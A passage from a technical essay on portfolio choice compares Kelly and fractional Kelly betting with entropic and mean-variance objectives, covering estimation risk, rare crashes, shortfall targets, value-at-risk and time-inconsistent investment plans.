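The Kelly investor borrows an amount equal to a quarter of her wealth to buy more stock, while the investor with γ = −1 keeps 37.5 per cent of hers on deposit. The latter's risk charge is 0.781 per cent, half the variance of her log-wealth, which leaves a score of 1.563 per cent. For her, the full Kelly position scores no higher than holding no stock, as in the coin example.

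### Growth against variance

Write c for the share of the Kelly position and e/σ for the Sharpe ratio, the excess return per unit of volatility (0.25 here). Substituting f = c e/σ² into the mean and variance gives

excess growth = (2c − c²) × (e/σ)²/2,

variance per year = c² × (e/σ)².

The first factor is the proportion of the maximum excess growth that the investor keeps, and c² is her variance as a proportion of Kelly's. Cutting the Kelly position by 10 per cent reduces excess growth by 1 per cent and variance by 19 per cent. Halving it reduces excess growth by a quarter and variance by three quarters.

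Above Kelly, growth falls while risk continues to rise. Positions of 0.5 and 1.5 times Kelly have the same growth rate, but the larger has three times the volatility. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy–Entropy Duality* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2026) therefore treats positive γ as of limited practical interest. At γ = 1/2, the portfolio has a volatility of 50 per cent but the same growth rate as a bank deposit.

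The same trade-off affects how long the investor waits for a given gain. Hakobyan and Lototsky's formulas imply that the Kelly investor takes 22 years on average to double her wealth relative to the deposit, and the half-Kelly investor 30 years. The Kelly investor's waiting time is less predictable, with a standard deviation of 38 years compared with 29 at half Kelly. After ten years, the Kelly investor has a 35 per cent chance of being behind the deposit, compared with 28 per cent at half Kelly.

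Hakobyan and Lototsky's main tool is the asymptotic variance, the rate at which the variance of log-wealth grows over a long period. They show that, with independent returns and no borrowing, it rises with the fraction invested. Every fractional Kelly stake therefore gives the highest growth available at its level of variance, even when returns are not normal.

They propose two measures for choosing a point on that frontier. The first is an asymptotic Sharpe ratio, the growth rate divided by the square root of the asymptotic variance. For the stock, with growth measured in excess of interest, it equals (1 − c/2) e/σ. It is 0.125 at full Kelly and 0.1875 at half Kelly, and it keeps rising as the position shrinks towards zero, so an investor who maximised it would never buy the stock. The same problem arises with the coin. The measure does give a sensible stake in one of their examples, a bet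 with a very heavy tail of gains. There it is highest at half the Kelly stake, where growth is about 10 per cent below the maximum.

The second measure, the ridge coefficient, subtracts a multiple of the asymptotic variance from the growth rate. This is the mean-variance objective on log-wealth, with γ equal to −2 times that multiple. For a coin that wins 75 per cent of the time, the paper reports that γ = −2 lowers the stake from 0.5 to about 0.2. It describes this as nearly 30 per cent lower, but the reduction is 60 per cent. Growth falls from 0.13 to 0.08 per toss, and the variance falls from 0.22 to 0.03.

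The asymptotic variance also captures risk that short-run volatility can miss. If the stock's expected return varies slowly around a fixed average, a constant position may have the same growth rate as before but a larger long-run variance. Suppose full investment in the stock still has a short-run volatility of 20 per cent but now has a long-run volatility of 30 per cent. The Kelly fraction remains 125 per cent, but the best constant fraction at γ = −1 falls from 62.5 to 38 per cent.

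### Kelly as a mean-variance rule

Markowitz's rule uses simple percentage returns rather than log returns. Over a short interval dt, the portfolio's expected excess return is fe dt and its variance is f²σ² dt. An investor with variance penalty λ maximises fe − (λ/2)f²σ² by choosing f = e/(λσ²). This equals the entropic fraction if λ = 1 − γ.

Kelly's rule is therefore a mean-variance rule with a penalty of 1. The two calculations differ only in where they account for volatility. The growth rate of log-wealth already has half the variance subtracted, and the investor adds a further penalty of −γ for her own caution. With simple returns, λ has to include both adjustments. For example, γ = −1 on log-wealth is equivalent to a penalty of 2 on simple returns.

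With several stocks, the Kelly formula becomes Σ⁻¹e, where e is the vector of excess returns and Σ is their covariance matrix. Each investor divides this by their own 1 − γ, so cautious and bold investors hold the stocks in the same proportions and differ only in how much they keep on deposit or borrow. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) uses this to test popular rules of thumb for dividing money between stocks. A rule that reproduces the Kelly proportions gives the right mix of stocks for every fractional Kelly investor.

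The agreement with Markowitz is exact only when trading is continuous. *Path Portfolio Optimization* (2026) expands the expected logarithm to second order over a longer trading period and finds an extra term, the square of the expected return. This term leaves the Kelly mix unchanged but divides its size by one plus the squared Sharpe ratio. For a stock with an expected yearly excess return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the holding falls from 125 to about 118 per cent of wealth.

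Even 118 per cent is too much for a Kelly investor who can trade only once a year. Under geometric Brownian motion, the price can fall by any percentage short of 100 within the year. If she borrows to buy stock, she runs some risk of losing everything and her expected log-wealth is minus infinity, so she can't borrow at all. In the continuous model she avoids ruin by selling continuously as the price falls, which Brockwell calls a practical impossibility. A holding of 62.5 per cent involves no borrowing, so it avoids ruin even without continuous trading.

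### A smaller position as a lower expected return

The cautious bettor's stake on the coin was the Kelly stake for a less favourable coin. On the stock, the cautious investor's holding is the Kelly holding for a lower excess return. If the excess return falls by δ, the relative entropy between the altered market and the true one is δ²/(2σ²) per year, and for negative γ the score of a fraction f is the minimum over δ of

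r + f(e − δ) − f²σ²/2 + δ²/(2σ²|γ|).

The minimum is at δ = |γ|fσ², and substituting this value back gives the usual risk charge. At γ = −1 and a holding of 62.5 per cent, δ is 2.5 percentage points, so the investor holds what a Kelly investor would hold if the excess return were 2.5 per cent instead of 5.

Lleo and Runggaldier use this duality to solve a more general problem in which the investor measures her wealth against a benchmark, such as a stock index. She puts a share 1/(1 − γ) of her wealth into the Kelly portfolio and the rest into a portfolio that tracks the benchmark, apart from a hedging term that is zero when market parameters are constant. If the benchmark is the stock itself, an investor with γ = −1 puts half of 125 per cent plus half of 100 per cent, or 112.5 per cent, of her wealth into the stock. She borrows to invest even though she is risk-averse, because being cautious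 now means staying close to the benchmark.

Sharma (2026), in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, applies relative entropy to the growth that an investor gives up by not following Kelly. For one stock this growth gap is

(e/σ − fσ)²/2,

and Sharma proves that it equals the relative entropy per year between the true market and the one in which f would be the Kelly fraction. At half Kelly, the gap is 0.781 per cent a year. Someone who really believed that the excess return was 2.5 per cent would expect to outgrow the full Kelly investor by the same 0.781 per cent. The two gaps are equal because all the parameters are constant, and in general they differ.

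Relative entropy also measures how fast evidence accumulates, so the growth gap determines how long it would take to correct that belief from price data. With a gap of 0.00781 a year, the data would take about 380 years on average to favour the true excess return over the false one by odds of 20 to 1, so an investor can mistakenly hold half the Kelly position for a lifetime without finding out.

### Betting less because the estimates are uncertain

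So far we have assumed that the investor knows the excess return and the volatility. She can learn the volatility quickly by observing prices frequently, but not the drift. The average log return over a period depends only on the first and last prices, so the prices in between don't improve her estimate of the drift. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (2026) puts the resulting standard error of the Sharpe ratio at roughly 1/√T after T years. After twenty years the standard error is 0.22, so if the true Sharpe ratio is 0.25, the estimated Kelly holding could easily be near zero or twice what it should be.

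Brockwell's example uses tax-adjusted estimates for an American share fund and a Treasury bond fund from 2001 to 2021, with interest at zero. The resulting Kelly portfolio is extreme, with 2.89 times the investor's capital in shares and 3.78 times in bonds, so she would have to borrow 5.67 times her capital. With half Kelly, she would still invest more than three times her capital.

Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, treat this sensitivity to estimates as a separate objection to Kelly from its large short-term risk. The distinction matters because an investor with γ = 0, who doesn't mind the risk, still has a reason to hold less than her estimated Kelly position. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, calculates how much less. Suppose that the true excess returns of the investments she considers vary around zero with variance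 s², and that her estimates add independent errors with variance τ². If she holds a share c of the estimated Kelly position, her expected excess growth is

(c s² − c²(s² + τ²)/2) / σ².

The best share is s²/(s² + τ²), which is equivalent to shrinking the estimate towards zero and then using full Kelly. When the errors are as large as the real differences between investments, the best share is one half, and full Kelly on the raw estimates has zero expected excess growth. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* reached a similar conclusion earlier for bets with an estimated chance of winning, and found that shrinking the stake improved on raw Kelly betting in simulations and on tennis data.

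Half Kelly can thus suit an investor with γ = −1 who knows the parameters, or one with γ = 0 who has poor estimates of them. Better data should lead the second investor, but not the first, to raise her stake.

Errors in the drift estimate also accumulate over time. Suppose an investor has shrunk her estimate to 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and fixes her fraction f for T years without learning anything more. Any error in the drift repeats every year, so it adds f² × 0.03² × T² to the variance of her log-wealth. The Kelly investor ignores this added variance and holds 125 per cent. For γ = −1, the best fraction is 0.05/(0.08 + 0.0009T), or 51 per cent over twenty years and 40 per cent over fifty. The entropic and mean-variance objectives still give the same best fraction because log-wealth is still normal, but that fraction now depends on the horizon.

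Lillo and colleagues propose options instead of a smaller stake for an investor who misjudges the size of a stock's moves. In their model, the stock moves up or down by fixed factors. The investor divides her money between two Kelly portfolios with different option positions, one of which does better if the moves are larger than she thinks and the other if they are smaller. Over a long horizon, her growth rate approaches that of the better portfolio and is never below that of the ordinary Kelly strategy. In their five-period simulations, the combination did not beat both of its parts. The gain also depends on option prices containing the same mistake as the investor's estimate. If other traders price the options using the true size of the moves, she has no such mispricing to exploit.

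## Two assets with equal mean and variance, one of them with rare crashes

The entropic and mean-variance objectives gave the same holding for the stock because its log returns are normal. They differ for two assets whose yearly log returns both have mean 0.02 and variance 0.01. The even asset has a log return of 0.12 (a gain of 12.7 per cent) or −0.08 (a loss of 7.7 per cent) with equal probability. The crash asset has a log return of 0.030 (a gain of 3 per cent) with probability 0.99 and −0.975 (a loss of 62 per cent) with probability 0.01.

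An investor who must put all her money into one of them gets these scores per year:

| γ | Mean-variance, either asset | Entropic, even asset | Entropic, crash asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| −1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.001 |
| −5 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.154 |
| −10 | −0.030 | −0.023 | −0.515 |

The mean-variance investor is indifferent between the two assets at every γ. The entropic investor with γ = −1 slightly prefers the asset without crashes. With γ = −2 she would rather hold cash at zero interest than the crash asset, and with γ = −5 she would accept a guaranteed loss of 14 per cent a year to avoid it.

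### The missing moments

The gap comes from the terms after the variance in the expansion of the entropic utility. The crash asset's third central moment is −0.00985. Multiplying it by γ²/6 at γ = −5 gives −0.041, eight times the size of the mean-variance score. The next three terms are −0.049, −0.046 and −0.032. Together, these four terms take the running total from −0.005 to −0.173, which overshoots the true value of −0.154. The total then oscillates before it settles. For the even asset, the third moment is zero and the fourth-order term adds 0.001, which closes almost all of the gap.

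Adding more moments doesn't always help. For the crash asset, the series converges only when γ is between −5.54 and 5.54. At γ = −6 it diverges, although the entropic utility is finite.

McCloud (2025), in *The Relative Entropy of Expectation and Price*, proves that the entropic score never falls below the worst possible outcome, which is −0.08 for the even asset. The mean-variance score, however, falls without limit as risk aversion grows. For any γ below −20, it ranks the even asset below a guaranteed return of −0.08, even though the asset never returns less than that.

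### The score as a worst case

The worst-case formulas for the coin and the stock are cases of a general rule. For negative γ, the entropic utility is the lowest expectation over all alternative probability models, after a charge for each model's relative entropy from the original. With p for the original model and q for an alternative, the relative entropy D(q, p) is the average of ln(q/p) under q, and

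μ^γ(X) = min over q of { E_q[X] + D(q, p)/|γ| }.

To prove this, multiply the probability of each outcome x by exp(γx) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Call the result p*. Writing out D(q, p*) and rearranging gives, for every q,

E_q[X] + D(q, p)/|γ| = μ^γ(X) + D(q, p*)/|γ|.

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two models coincide. The left side is therefore smallest at q = p*, where it equals μ^γ(X). McCloud presents the identity as a form of Donsker and Varadhan's variational formula.

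For the crash asset at γ = −5, an alternative model is just a different crash probability:

| Crash probability | Expected log return | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 30% | −0.271 | 0.156 | −0.116 |
| 61% | −0.579 | 0.425 | −0.154 |
| 90% | −0.874 | 0.764 | −0.110 |

The minimum is at a crash probability of 61 per cent because exp(γx) is 131 for the crash and 0.86 for an ordinary year. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives weights of 0.01 × 131 = 1.31 for the crash and 0.99 × 0.86 = 0.85 for ordinary years, so the crash's share is 1.31/2.16. For the even asset, the same calculation raises the probability of the bad year only from 50 to 73 per cent.

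The investor may be certain that the true figure is 1 per cent, and the 61 per cent then reflects her dislike of large losses rather than a forecast. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use the same formula for someone who doubts her model and wants a decision that holds up if it is wrong. Eden and colleagues derive such formulas for an investor with no doubts. They cite a 2011 proof by Tomasz Strzalecki that the two accounts predict the same choices, which means we can't tell from an investor's purchases which account describes her.

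### Why more years do not help

A longer horizon does not reduce the mean-variance score's error, which stays at 0.149 a year. The crash asset's total log return does look increasingly normal, as its skewness shrinks from −9.8 over one year to −1.0 over a hundred independent years and −0.1 over ten thousand.

In *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, Merton and Samuelson (1974) warned against assuming that an investor who maximises expected utility can find a nearly optimal portfolio from the mean and variance of log-wealth. This mistake is subtler than the one Samuelson attributed to Kelly's followers, and it comes from misapplying the central limit theorem rather than the law of large numbers. The product of many independent returns, suitably normalised, does approach a log-normal distribution, but concluding that the mean and variance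 are therefore enough to choose a portfolio confuses two limits.

The normal approximation is good within a fixed number of standard deviations of the mean. If returns were normal, the exponential average over n years would depend mostly on histories about |γ|σ√n standard deviations below the mean. At γ = −5 that is 5 standard deviations after a hundred years and 50 after ten thousand, so the histories that matter eventually fall outside the range where the approximation is good. For the crash asset they are even further from the mean. A century with 61 crashes is 60 standard deviations below it and has a true probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, but the normal approximation gives about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰.

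The portfolio goes wrong as well as the score. Suppose the investor can keep part of her money in cash at zero interest and resets the proportions every year. With γ = −5, these are the best constant holdings:

| Objective | Even asset | Crash asset |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic | 42% | 36% |
| Mean-variance on log-wealth | 41% | 54% |

The mean-variance investor puts more into the crash asset than into the even one. Keeping half her money in cash shrinks her log loss in a crash by more than half, from 0.975 to 0.37. This cuts the variance sharply, so she buys more of the asset. For the entropic investor, holding 54 per cent instead of 36 lowers the yearly score from 0.0055 to 0.0021. Merton and Samuelson introduced an "initial wealth equivalent" to rank portfolios consistently. Expressed in starting wealth, the larger holding over a hundred years is as bad for the entropic investor as losing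 29 per cent of her money at the outset.

Dilution also improves the crash asset's entropic score. The score is −0.154 for an investor who holds nothing else, but at the best holdings it rises to 0.0055, slightly above the even asset's 0.0052.

Merton and Samuelson identified a limit in which the log-normal approximation does work. The horizon stays fixed while the investor divides it into more and more independent intervals. If each interval has a distribution shaped like the crash asset's, scaled down to keep the year's mean and variance the same, the entropic score at γ = −5 rises to −0.022 with monthly intervals and to −0.008 with 250 trading days. It approaches the mean-variance score of −0.005 because the individual shocks shrink, so that a "crash" is only about 6 per cent with daily intervals.

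Real crashes need not get smaller as the time intervals get shorter. For example, a price might drift up by 0.03 a year in logs and fall by 63 per cent at random moments, once a century on average. Its log return has the same mean and variance as before, but its entropic score is −0.265 however short the intervals are.

Merton and Samuelson's argument applies to an investor who maximises expected utility, so some other kind of preference might still justify looking only at the mean and variance of log-wealth. *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* (1993) proposes such a justification for portfolios whose performance depends on an infinite sequence of returns.

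### A target growth rate in place of γ

Fund managers often have to meet a target growth rate. *A Large Deviations Approach to Portfolio Analysis* (Stutzer, 2000) proposed ranking portfolios by how fast the probability of underperforming such a target falls as the horizon grows. *Portfolio choice with endogenous utility* (Stutzer, 2011) showed that an investor who minimises this probability behaves as if she had power utility, with a risk aversion that depends on her target.

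As shown earlier, every negative γ bounds the chance of a shortfall by exp(−|γ|(J(γ) − ℓ)T), where J(γ) is a strategy's entropic score and ℓ is the target. Cramér's theorem shows that, for independent returns, the best of these bounds shrinks at the same exponential rate as the true probability. That rate is the maximum of |γ|(J(γ) − ℓ) over negative γ, and the investor wants a strategy that makes it as large as possible.

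Huyên Pham's survey, *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment*, shows when one can reverse the order of the two steps. One then finds the best risk-sensitive strategy for each γ first, and afterwards picks the γ that maximises |γ|(J(γ) − ℓ), where J(γ) is the best score for that γ. The main condition is that γJ(γ) is a smooth function of γ.

For the stock with constant drift and volatility, the answer is simple. Let g be Kelly's growth rate in excess of interest, 3.125 per cent in the earlier example. The best excess score is g/(1 − γ), so she maximises

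|γ| (g/(1 − γ) − ℓ),

with ℓ also in excess of interest. The derivative is zero where 1 − γ = √(g/ℓ), so she should hold the share √(ℓ/g) of the Kelly position. A target of a quarter of Kelly's excess growth, 0.78 per cent, calls for half Kelly, or γ = −1. Over a hundred years, the half-Kelly investor has an 11 per cent chance of missing this target and the full Kelly investor 17 per cent, although Kelly's average growth is higher.

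An investor can meet a target no higher than the interest rate with the deposit alone. If the target is above Kelly's growth rate, the probability of reaching it tends to zero over time under any strategy. Pham's other duality theorem covers an investor who wants to keep that probability as large as possible, and the matching γ is positive. For example, a target of 2.25 times Kelly's excess growth leads to 1.5 times the Kelly position. Positive γ would rarely suit an ordinary investor, but it might suit a manager who loses her job unless she beats an ambitious benchmark. *On minimizing a portfolio's shortfall probability* (Puhalskii and Stutzer, 2016) extends the downside problem to a market where returns and volatilities depend on an economic factor, and constructs portfolios that come as close as desired to the best decay rate.

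Converting γ to a target growth rate also helps show how extreme it is. An investor who worries about negative growth has a target of ℓ = 0, which corresponds to γ = −1.1 if they hold only the crash asset and γ = −2.0 if they hold only the even asset. For an investor who holds only the crash asset, γ = −5 is extreme because it corresponds to a target of −0.58 a year, which nobody would choose. This is the expected log return in the model with 61 per cent crashes.

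### Tails that nobody can estimate

All this assumes that the investor knows the crash probability. A fifty-year record of the crash asset has a 60 per cent chance of containing no crash, in which case the asset appears to return a riskless 3 per cent a year. Raising the true crash probability from 0.5 to 2 per cent would lower the entropic score at γ = −5 from −0.083 to −0.248, but the mean-variance score only from 0.012 to −0.040. Critics can fairly say that the entropic investor bases her decision on the crash probability, the number she knows least about.

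The mean-variance objective offers less protection than that comparison suggests. The crash accounts for 99 per cent of the crash asset's variance, so an investor who hasn't seen a crash also badly underestimates the variance. Her mean-variance score is steadier mainly because it gives the crash too little weight.

The entropic score can even be minus infinity. For negative γ it is finite only if E[exp(γX)] is finite, which requires the probability of very low log returns to fall off fast enough. If log returns follow Student's t distribution, a common model for heavy-tailed returns, a fully invested portfolio scores minus infinity for every negative γ. Jelito and Stettner (2026), in *Long-run risk-sensitive portfolio optimisation with proportional transaction costs*, rule this out by assuming that the exponential moments of losses are finite. Their conditions on gains are much weaker. In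 one of their examples, the probability that the log return exceeds t falls only as 1/t², so the expected price is infinite. The entropic score is still finite, but the large gains make the variance of the log return infinite and the mean-variance score minus infinity.

The most useful response to a score of minus infinity is to hold some cash, which an investor can do without knowing the exact shape of the tail. If she puts a share f < 1 of her wealth into an asset without borrowing, she can't lose more than that share, so her log return can't fall below ln(1 − f) and her score is finite whatever the tail looks like. Even if the crash wiped out the asset, the investor with γ = −5 would still hold 16 per cent of her wealth in it.

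The investor still needs a rough crash probability. Her best holding of the original crash asset is 36 per cent if that probability is 1 per cent, 49 per cent if it is 0.5 per cent, and 21 per cent if it is 2 per cent. These changes are large, but they are easier to accept than a score that jumps to minus infinity. When exponential moments don't exist, McCloud's model for pricing derivatives adds a quadratic term that damps the largest events. This makes the calculation finite, but if the result depends on the size of the damping, the user has to choose one more parameter.

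Better estimates would not settle every objection. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that rare catastrophes dominate expected utility because uncertainty about the model itself creates heavy tails. Eden and colleagues argue that compounding alone has the same effect over long horizons, even when the investor knows the model. They cite the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, who calls people fanatics if negligible probabilities of enormous rewards drive their choices, but they take no position themselves. They also cite a reply to Weitzman by Antony Millner, who considers power utility the weakest point of Weitzman's argument. His criticism is relevant to the entropic objective because it is also power utility.

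Whether the probabilities are negligible depends on how much of the crash asset the investor holds. If she holds nothing else, her score over a century depends on histories with a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴, and it is hard to see why she should care about those. At her best holding of 36 per cent, the crash probability in the worst-case model is 3.6 per cent, or about four crashes in a century. The actual probability of four crashes is 1.5 per cent, which a sensible person may well plan for. Over a thousand years, the same rate gives 36 crashes, which have an actual probability of about one in ten billion, so the charge of fanaticism is strong again at very long horizons. These rare histories also make exponential averages hard to estimate by simulation.

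### Limits on value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Banks and regulators usually control tail risk with value-at-risk or expected shortfall instead. Value-at-risk at the 5 per cent level is the loss that an investor has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall is her average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Both can be finite even when exponential moments are infinite.

On log returns, the 5 per cent value-at-risk is 0.08 for the even asset and −0.030, a gain, for the crash asset. The crash doesn't affect this measure because its probability is only 1 per cent, below the 5 per cent cut-off. A limit on value-at-risk would therefore steer the investor towards the crash asset. Expected shortfall includes the crash and is 0.171 for the crash asset and 0.08 for the even one.

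Wei and Xu (2021), in *Dynamic growth-optimum portfolio choice under risk control*, study an investor who maximises λ times the expected log return minus one of these risk measures, where λ is her tolerance for risk. She can continuously trade a stock with constant drift and volatility, which lets her build almost any pattern of final wealth. The solution divides market outcomes into good, middle and bad.

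Applied to the earlier stock over ten years, with λ = 9 and a 5 per cent level, their formulas give the following final wealth, as a multiple of what the deposit would have paid:

| Outcomes | Value-at-risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 × Kelly wealth (71% of cases) | 0.9 × Kelly wealth (82%) |
| Middle | 0.80, fixed (24%) | 0.60, fixed (17%) |
| Bad | 0.9 × Kelly wealth, at most 0.34 (5%) | 2.9 × Kelly wealth, at most 0.60 (1%) |

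Under value-at-risk, the investor secures a minimum wealth in 95 per cent of cases, funded partly by leaving the worst 5 per cent uninsured. Her wealth drops from 0.80 to 0.34 as soon as the market enters that worst 5 per cent. Under expected shortfall her wealth has no such drop, and in the very worst markets she has almost three times as much as the Kelly investor. An investor who cares only about value-at-risk (λ = 0) stakes everything on an option that pays a fixed sum with 95 per cent probability and nothing otherwise, so her expected log return is minus infinity.

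Wei and Xu recommend applying risk measures such as value-at-risk and expected shortfall to log returns because, when applied to final wealth, they leave no real trade-off between risk and expected wealth. With log returns, an investor can start from the Kelly portfolio and gradually give up expected growth for less risk. Given the shape of the bad outcomes under value-at-risk, expected shortfall seems the better choice.

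Both measures apply to the average log return over the whole horizon, so they fall as the horizon lengthens, as Hsieh and Wong's variance penalty does. For the full Kelly position in the stock, the 5 per cent value-at-risk relative to the deposit is 9.9 per cent a year over ten years and 1.0 per cent a year over a hundred. Over a thousand years it is −1.8 per cent a year, meaning that even the 5 per cent quantile beats the deposit. The entropic charge on the same position at γ = −1 is 3.125 per cent a year at every horizon.

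## A two-step plan that the mean-variance investor abandons

So far each investor has chosen a strategy once, at the start. But many plans include later decisions that the investor may no longer agree with when the time comes. In this two-step example, a fair coin is tossed first. Heads gives a log return of 0.4, a gain of 49 per cent, and leaves the investor with no further decision. After tails, she can stay at a log return of 0 or take a gamble with an equal chance of a log return of 0.3 or −0.1, a gain of 35 per cent or a loss of 10 per cent. Her γ is −8.

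If she plans to stay after tails, her total log return has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04. If she plans to gamble, it has mean 0.25 and variance 0.0425. The mean-variance score is the mean minus four times the variance.

| | Mean-variance, stay | Mean-variance, gamble | Entropic, stay | Entropic, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| After tails | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.018 |

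The mean-variance investor plans to gamble but refuses when the coin comes up tails, even though her γ has not changed and her plan covered that case. The entropic investor rejects the gamble at both dates, while a Kelly investor, who looks only at the means, accepts it at both.

The mean-variance investor reverses her decision for any γ between −40 and −5, or between −20 and −2.5 if all the amounts are doubled. The entropic investor accepts the gamble if her γ is above about −6.1 and rejects it below that, and she makes the same choice before the toss and after tails.

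### The benefit that disappears after the toss

The law of total variance splits the variance of the log return X into two parts:

Var[X] = E[Var[X | toss]] + Var[E[X | toss]].

The first part is the average variance that remains once the investor has seen the coin. The second is the variance of the branch means, which reflects the gap between her average results after heads and after tails. If she stays after tails, the two parts are 0 and 0.04. If she gambles, they are 0.02 and 0.0225. The second part falls because the gamble raises the mean of the tails branch from 0 to 0.1, closer to the heads mean of 0.4. Viewed from before the toss, this narrower gap offsets 0.0175 of the 0.02 that the gamble adds, so gambling raises the overall mean by 0.05 and the variance by only 0.0025.

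After tails, there is no longer a gap to narrow. The gamble now has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04, and four times that variance is 0.16, which is more than the mean.

Czichowsky (2010), in *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time*, writes the same decomposition in terms of scores. Today's score is the expected value of the later score, minus a charge for the variance of the later means:

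| | Stay | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score after the toss | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Charge for the gap between branches | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Score before the toss | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Basak and Chabakauri's *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* gives an economic explanation for why the investor abandons her plan. She plans her later trades partly to offset the risk of her earlier ones. By the time she makes the later trades, she knows how the earlier ones turned out, so she no longer has that risk to offset and chooses differently.

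This is why Bellman's principle fails for variance. Under this principle, the rest of a best plan must be best from whatever situation the investor has reached. She can then work backwards, replacing each later situation with the best score available there. In the example, working backwards gives "stay" after tails and a score of 0.04 before the toss, so it misses the plan that scores 0.08. A Bellman equation can handle a penalty that depends only on the present action, but the penalty for the gap also depends on what the investor will do later.

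Vigna (2021), in *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems*, describes the difficulty as one of linearity. Since the variance is E[X²] − (E[X])², the score at γ = −8 is

E[X − 4X²] + 4(E[X])².

The first term is an ordinary expectation, so its value before the toss is the average of its values in the two branches. The second term is the square of an expectation, and averaging the squares of the branch means gives a different number. Dynamic programming works for objectives that contain only terms like the first.

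The prize for heads also affects what the investor plans to do after tails. If heads pays h instead of 0.4, the plan to gamble scores 0.2h − 0.04 more than the plan to stay, so she plans to gamble only if h is above 0.2. Yet when she has to choose, the coin has already landed tails and she can no longer win h. The independence axiom of expected utility theory rules out this effect of h, because it requires that an outcome common to two plans not affect the choice between them. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, recall that Mark Machina and others found that preferences which violate this axiom lead to dynamic inconsistency, at least if the person does not update them suitably.

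Czichowsky mentions another possible cause, that a mean-variance investor can prefer less to more. This happens here if she plans to stay after tails, because a heads prize of 0.25 would score 0.0625, while the actual prize of 0.4 scores 0.04. But removing this fault would not be enough, because an investor who never prefers less to more can also abandon her plan. Suppose an investor judges a plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes, which is expected shortfall at the 50 per cent level with the sign changed. Before the toss, the worst half of either plan is the tails branch. It averages 0.1 if she gambles and 0 if she stays, so she plans to gamble. After tails, the worst half of the gamble is a loss of 0.1, while staying still gives 0, so she refuses to gamble.

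### Why the entropic score cannot reverse

Write μ^γ(X | toss) for the entropic utility that the investor will calculate once she has seen the coin. By definition,

exp(γ μ^γ(X | toss)) = E[exp(γX) | toss].

Averaging both sides over heads and tails gives E[exp(γX)] on the right, because the average of the conditional expectations is the overall expectation. Taking logarithms and dividing by γ then gives

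μ^γ(μ^γ(X | toss)) = μ^γ(X).

The investor can therefore replace each branch with its later score, treat those scores as sure amounts, and get the same result as evaluating the whole plan at once. In the example, the branch scores are 0.4 after heads and −0.018 after tails if she gambles. The entropic utility of an even chance of these two amounts is 0.064, as in the table.

The score before the toss also rises whenever a branch score rises. For negative γ, a higher branch score v lowers exp(γv), and dividing the logarithm by γ turns this into a higher score. So if two plans agree after heads and one is better after tails, that plan is also better before the toss. The prize for heads affects the size of the improvement but can't turn it into a loss. When the investor plans to stay, the tails branch has 96 per cent of the exponential weight, so a gamble that lowers the score by 0.0184 after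 tails lowers it by 0.0177 before the toss.

The same argument works for any expected utility. The expected utility of final wealth W, E[u(W)], is the probability-weighted average of its values in the branches, so an improvement in one branch raises the total. The argument requires the investor to keep the same utility function of the same final wealth. Some versions of the entropic objective break this condition, for example by discounting later returns or letting γ change over time, and their plans can then become inconsistent too.

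### Naive, committed and foresighted investors

The economist Robert Strotz set out the possible responses to such a reversal in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, without any risk. The conflict came from how that person discounted the future, but the same responses apply when it comes from variance.

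An investor who doesn't notice the problem chooses the best plan at each date and follows it until she next reconsiders. Strotz called such an investor a "spendthrift", and later authors call her naive. In the example, she expects to gamble after tails and then doesn't. She values her prospects at 0.08, but they are worth 0.04 given what she will actually do.

An investor who foresees the reversal can precommit by removing the later choice or penalizing a change of mind. Before the toss, she might sign a contract to take the gamble if tails comes up. A sure cost lowers her score by its size in log-wealth, so she would pay as much as 0.04 in log-wealth, or 3.9 per cent of her wealth, for a contract that raised her score from 0.04 to 0.08. An entropic investor would pay nothing for it. Strotz saw the same motive in savings clubs that paid poor returns, and in his own choice to receive his salary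 over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest he could have used.

If she can't bind herself, she can still anticipate what she will do. Strotz called this consistent planning and described it as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". She will stay after tails, so she plans to do so and values her prospects at 0.04.

The naive investor and the consistent planner act the same way when this is the only decision, but an earlier choice can lead them to act differently. Suppose that, before the toss, the investor can take a sure log return of 0.06 instead of the coin. The naive investor compares the sure return with 0.08, chooses the coin, and gets a prospect worth 0.04. The consistent planner compares the sure return with 0.04 and takes it. An investor who can precommit chooses the coin and gets a prospect worth 0.08.

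*Variance strikes back* (2025) summarises how Robert Pollak, and later Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, turned consistent planning into a game between a person's successive selves. A solution of this game is an equilibrium strategy. Cao and colleagues look for one in continuous time for their own objective on log returns.

### The case for precommitting

Strotz thought it rational to drop yesterday's plan when today's preferences differ, and equally rational to precommit, which means trying today to make sure that tomorrow's behaviour serves today's wishes. Later regret doesn't show that a commitment was a mistake, since a commitment is useful only if the person might come to regret it.

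There is also a way to describe the committed investor in which she looks perfectly consistent. Her plan to gamble has a mean of 0.25. Fix that number in the formula for the score, and the plan also maximises

E[3X − 4X²],

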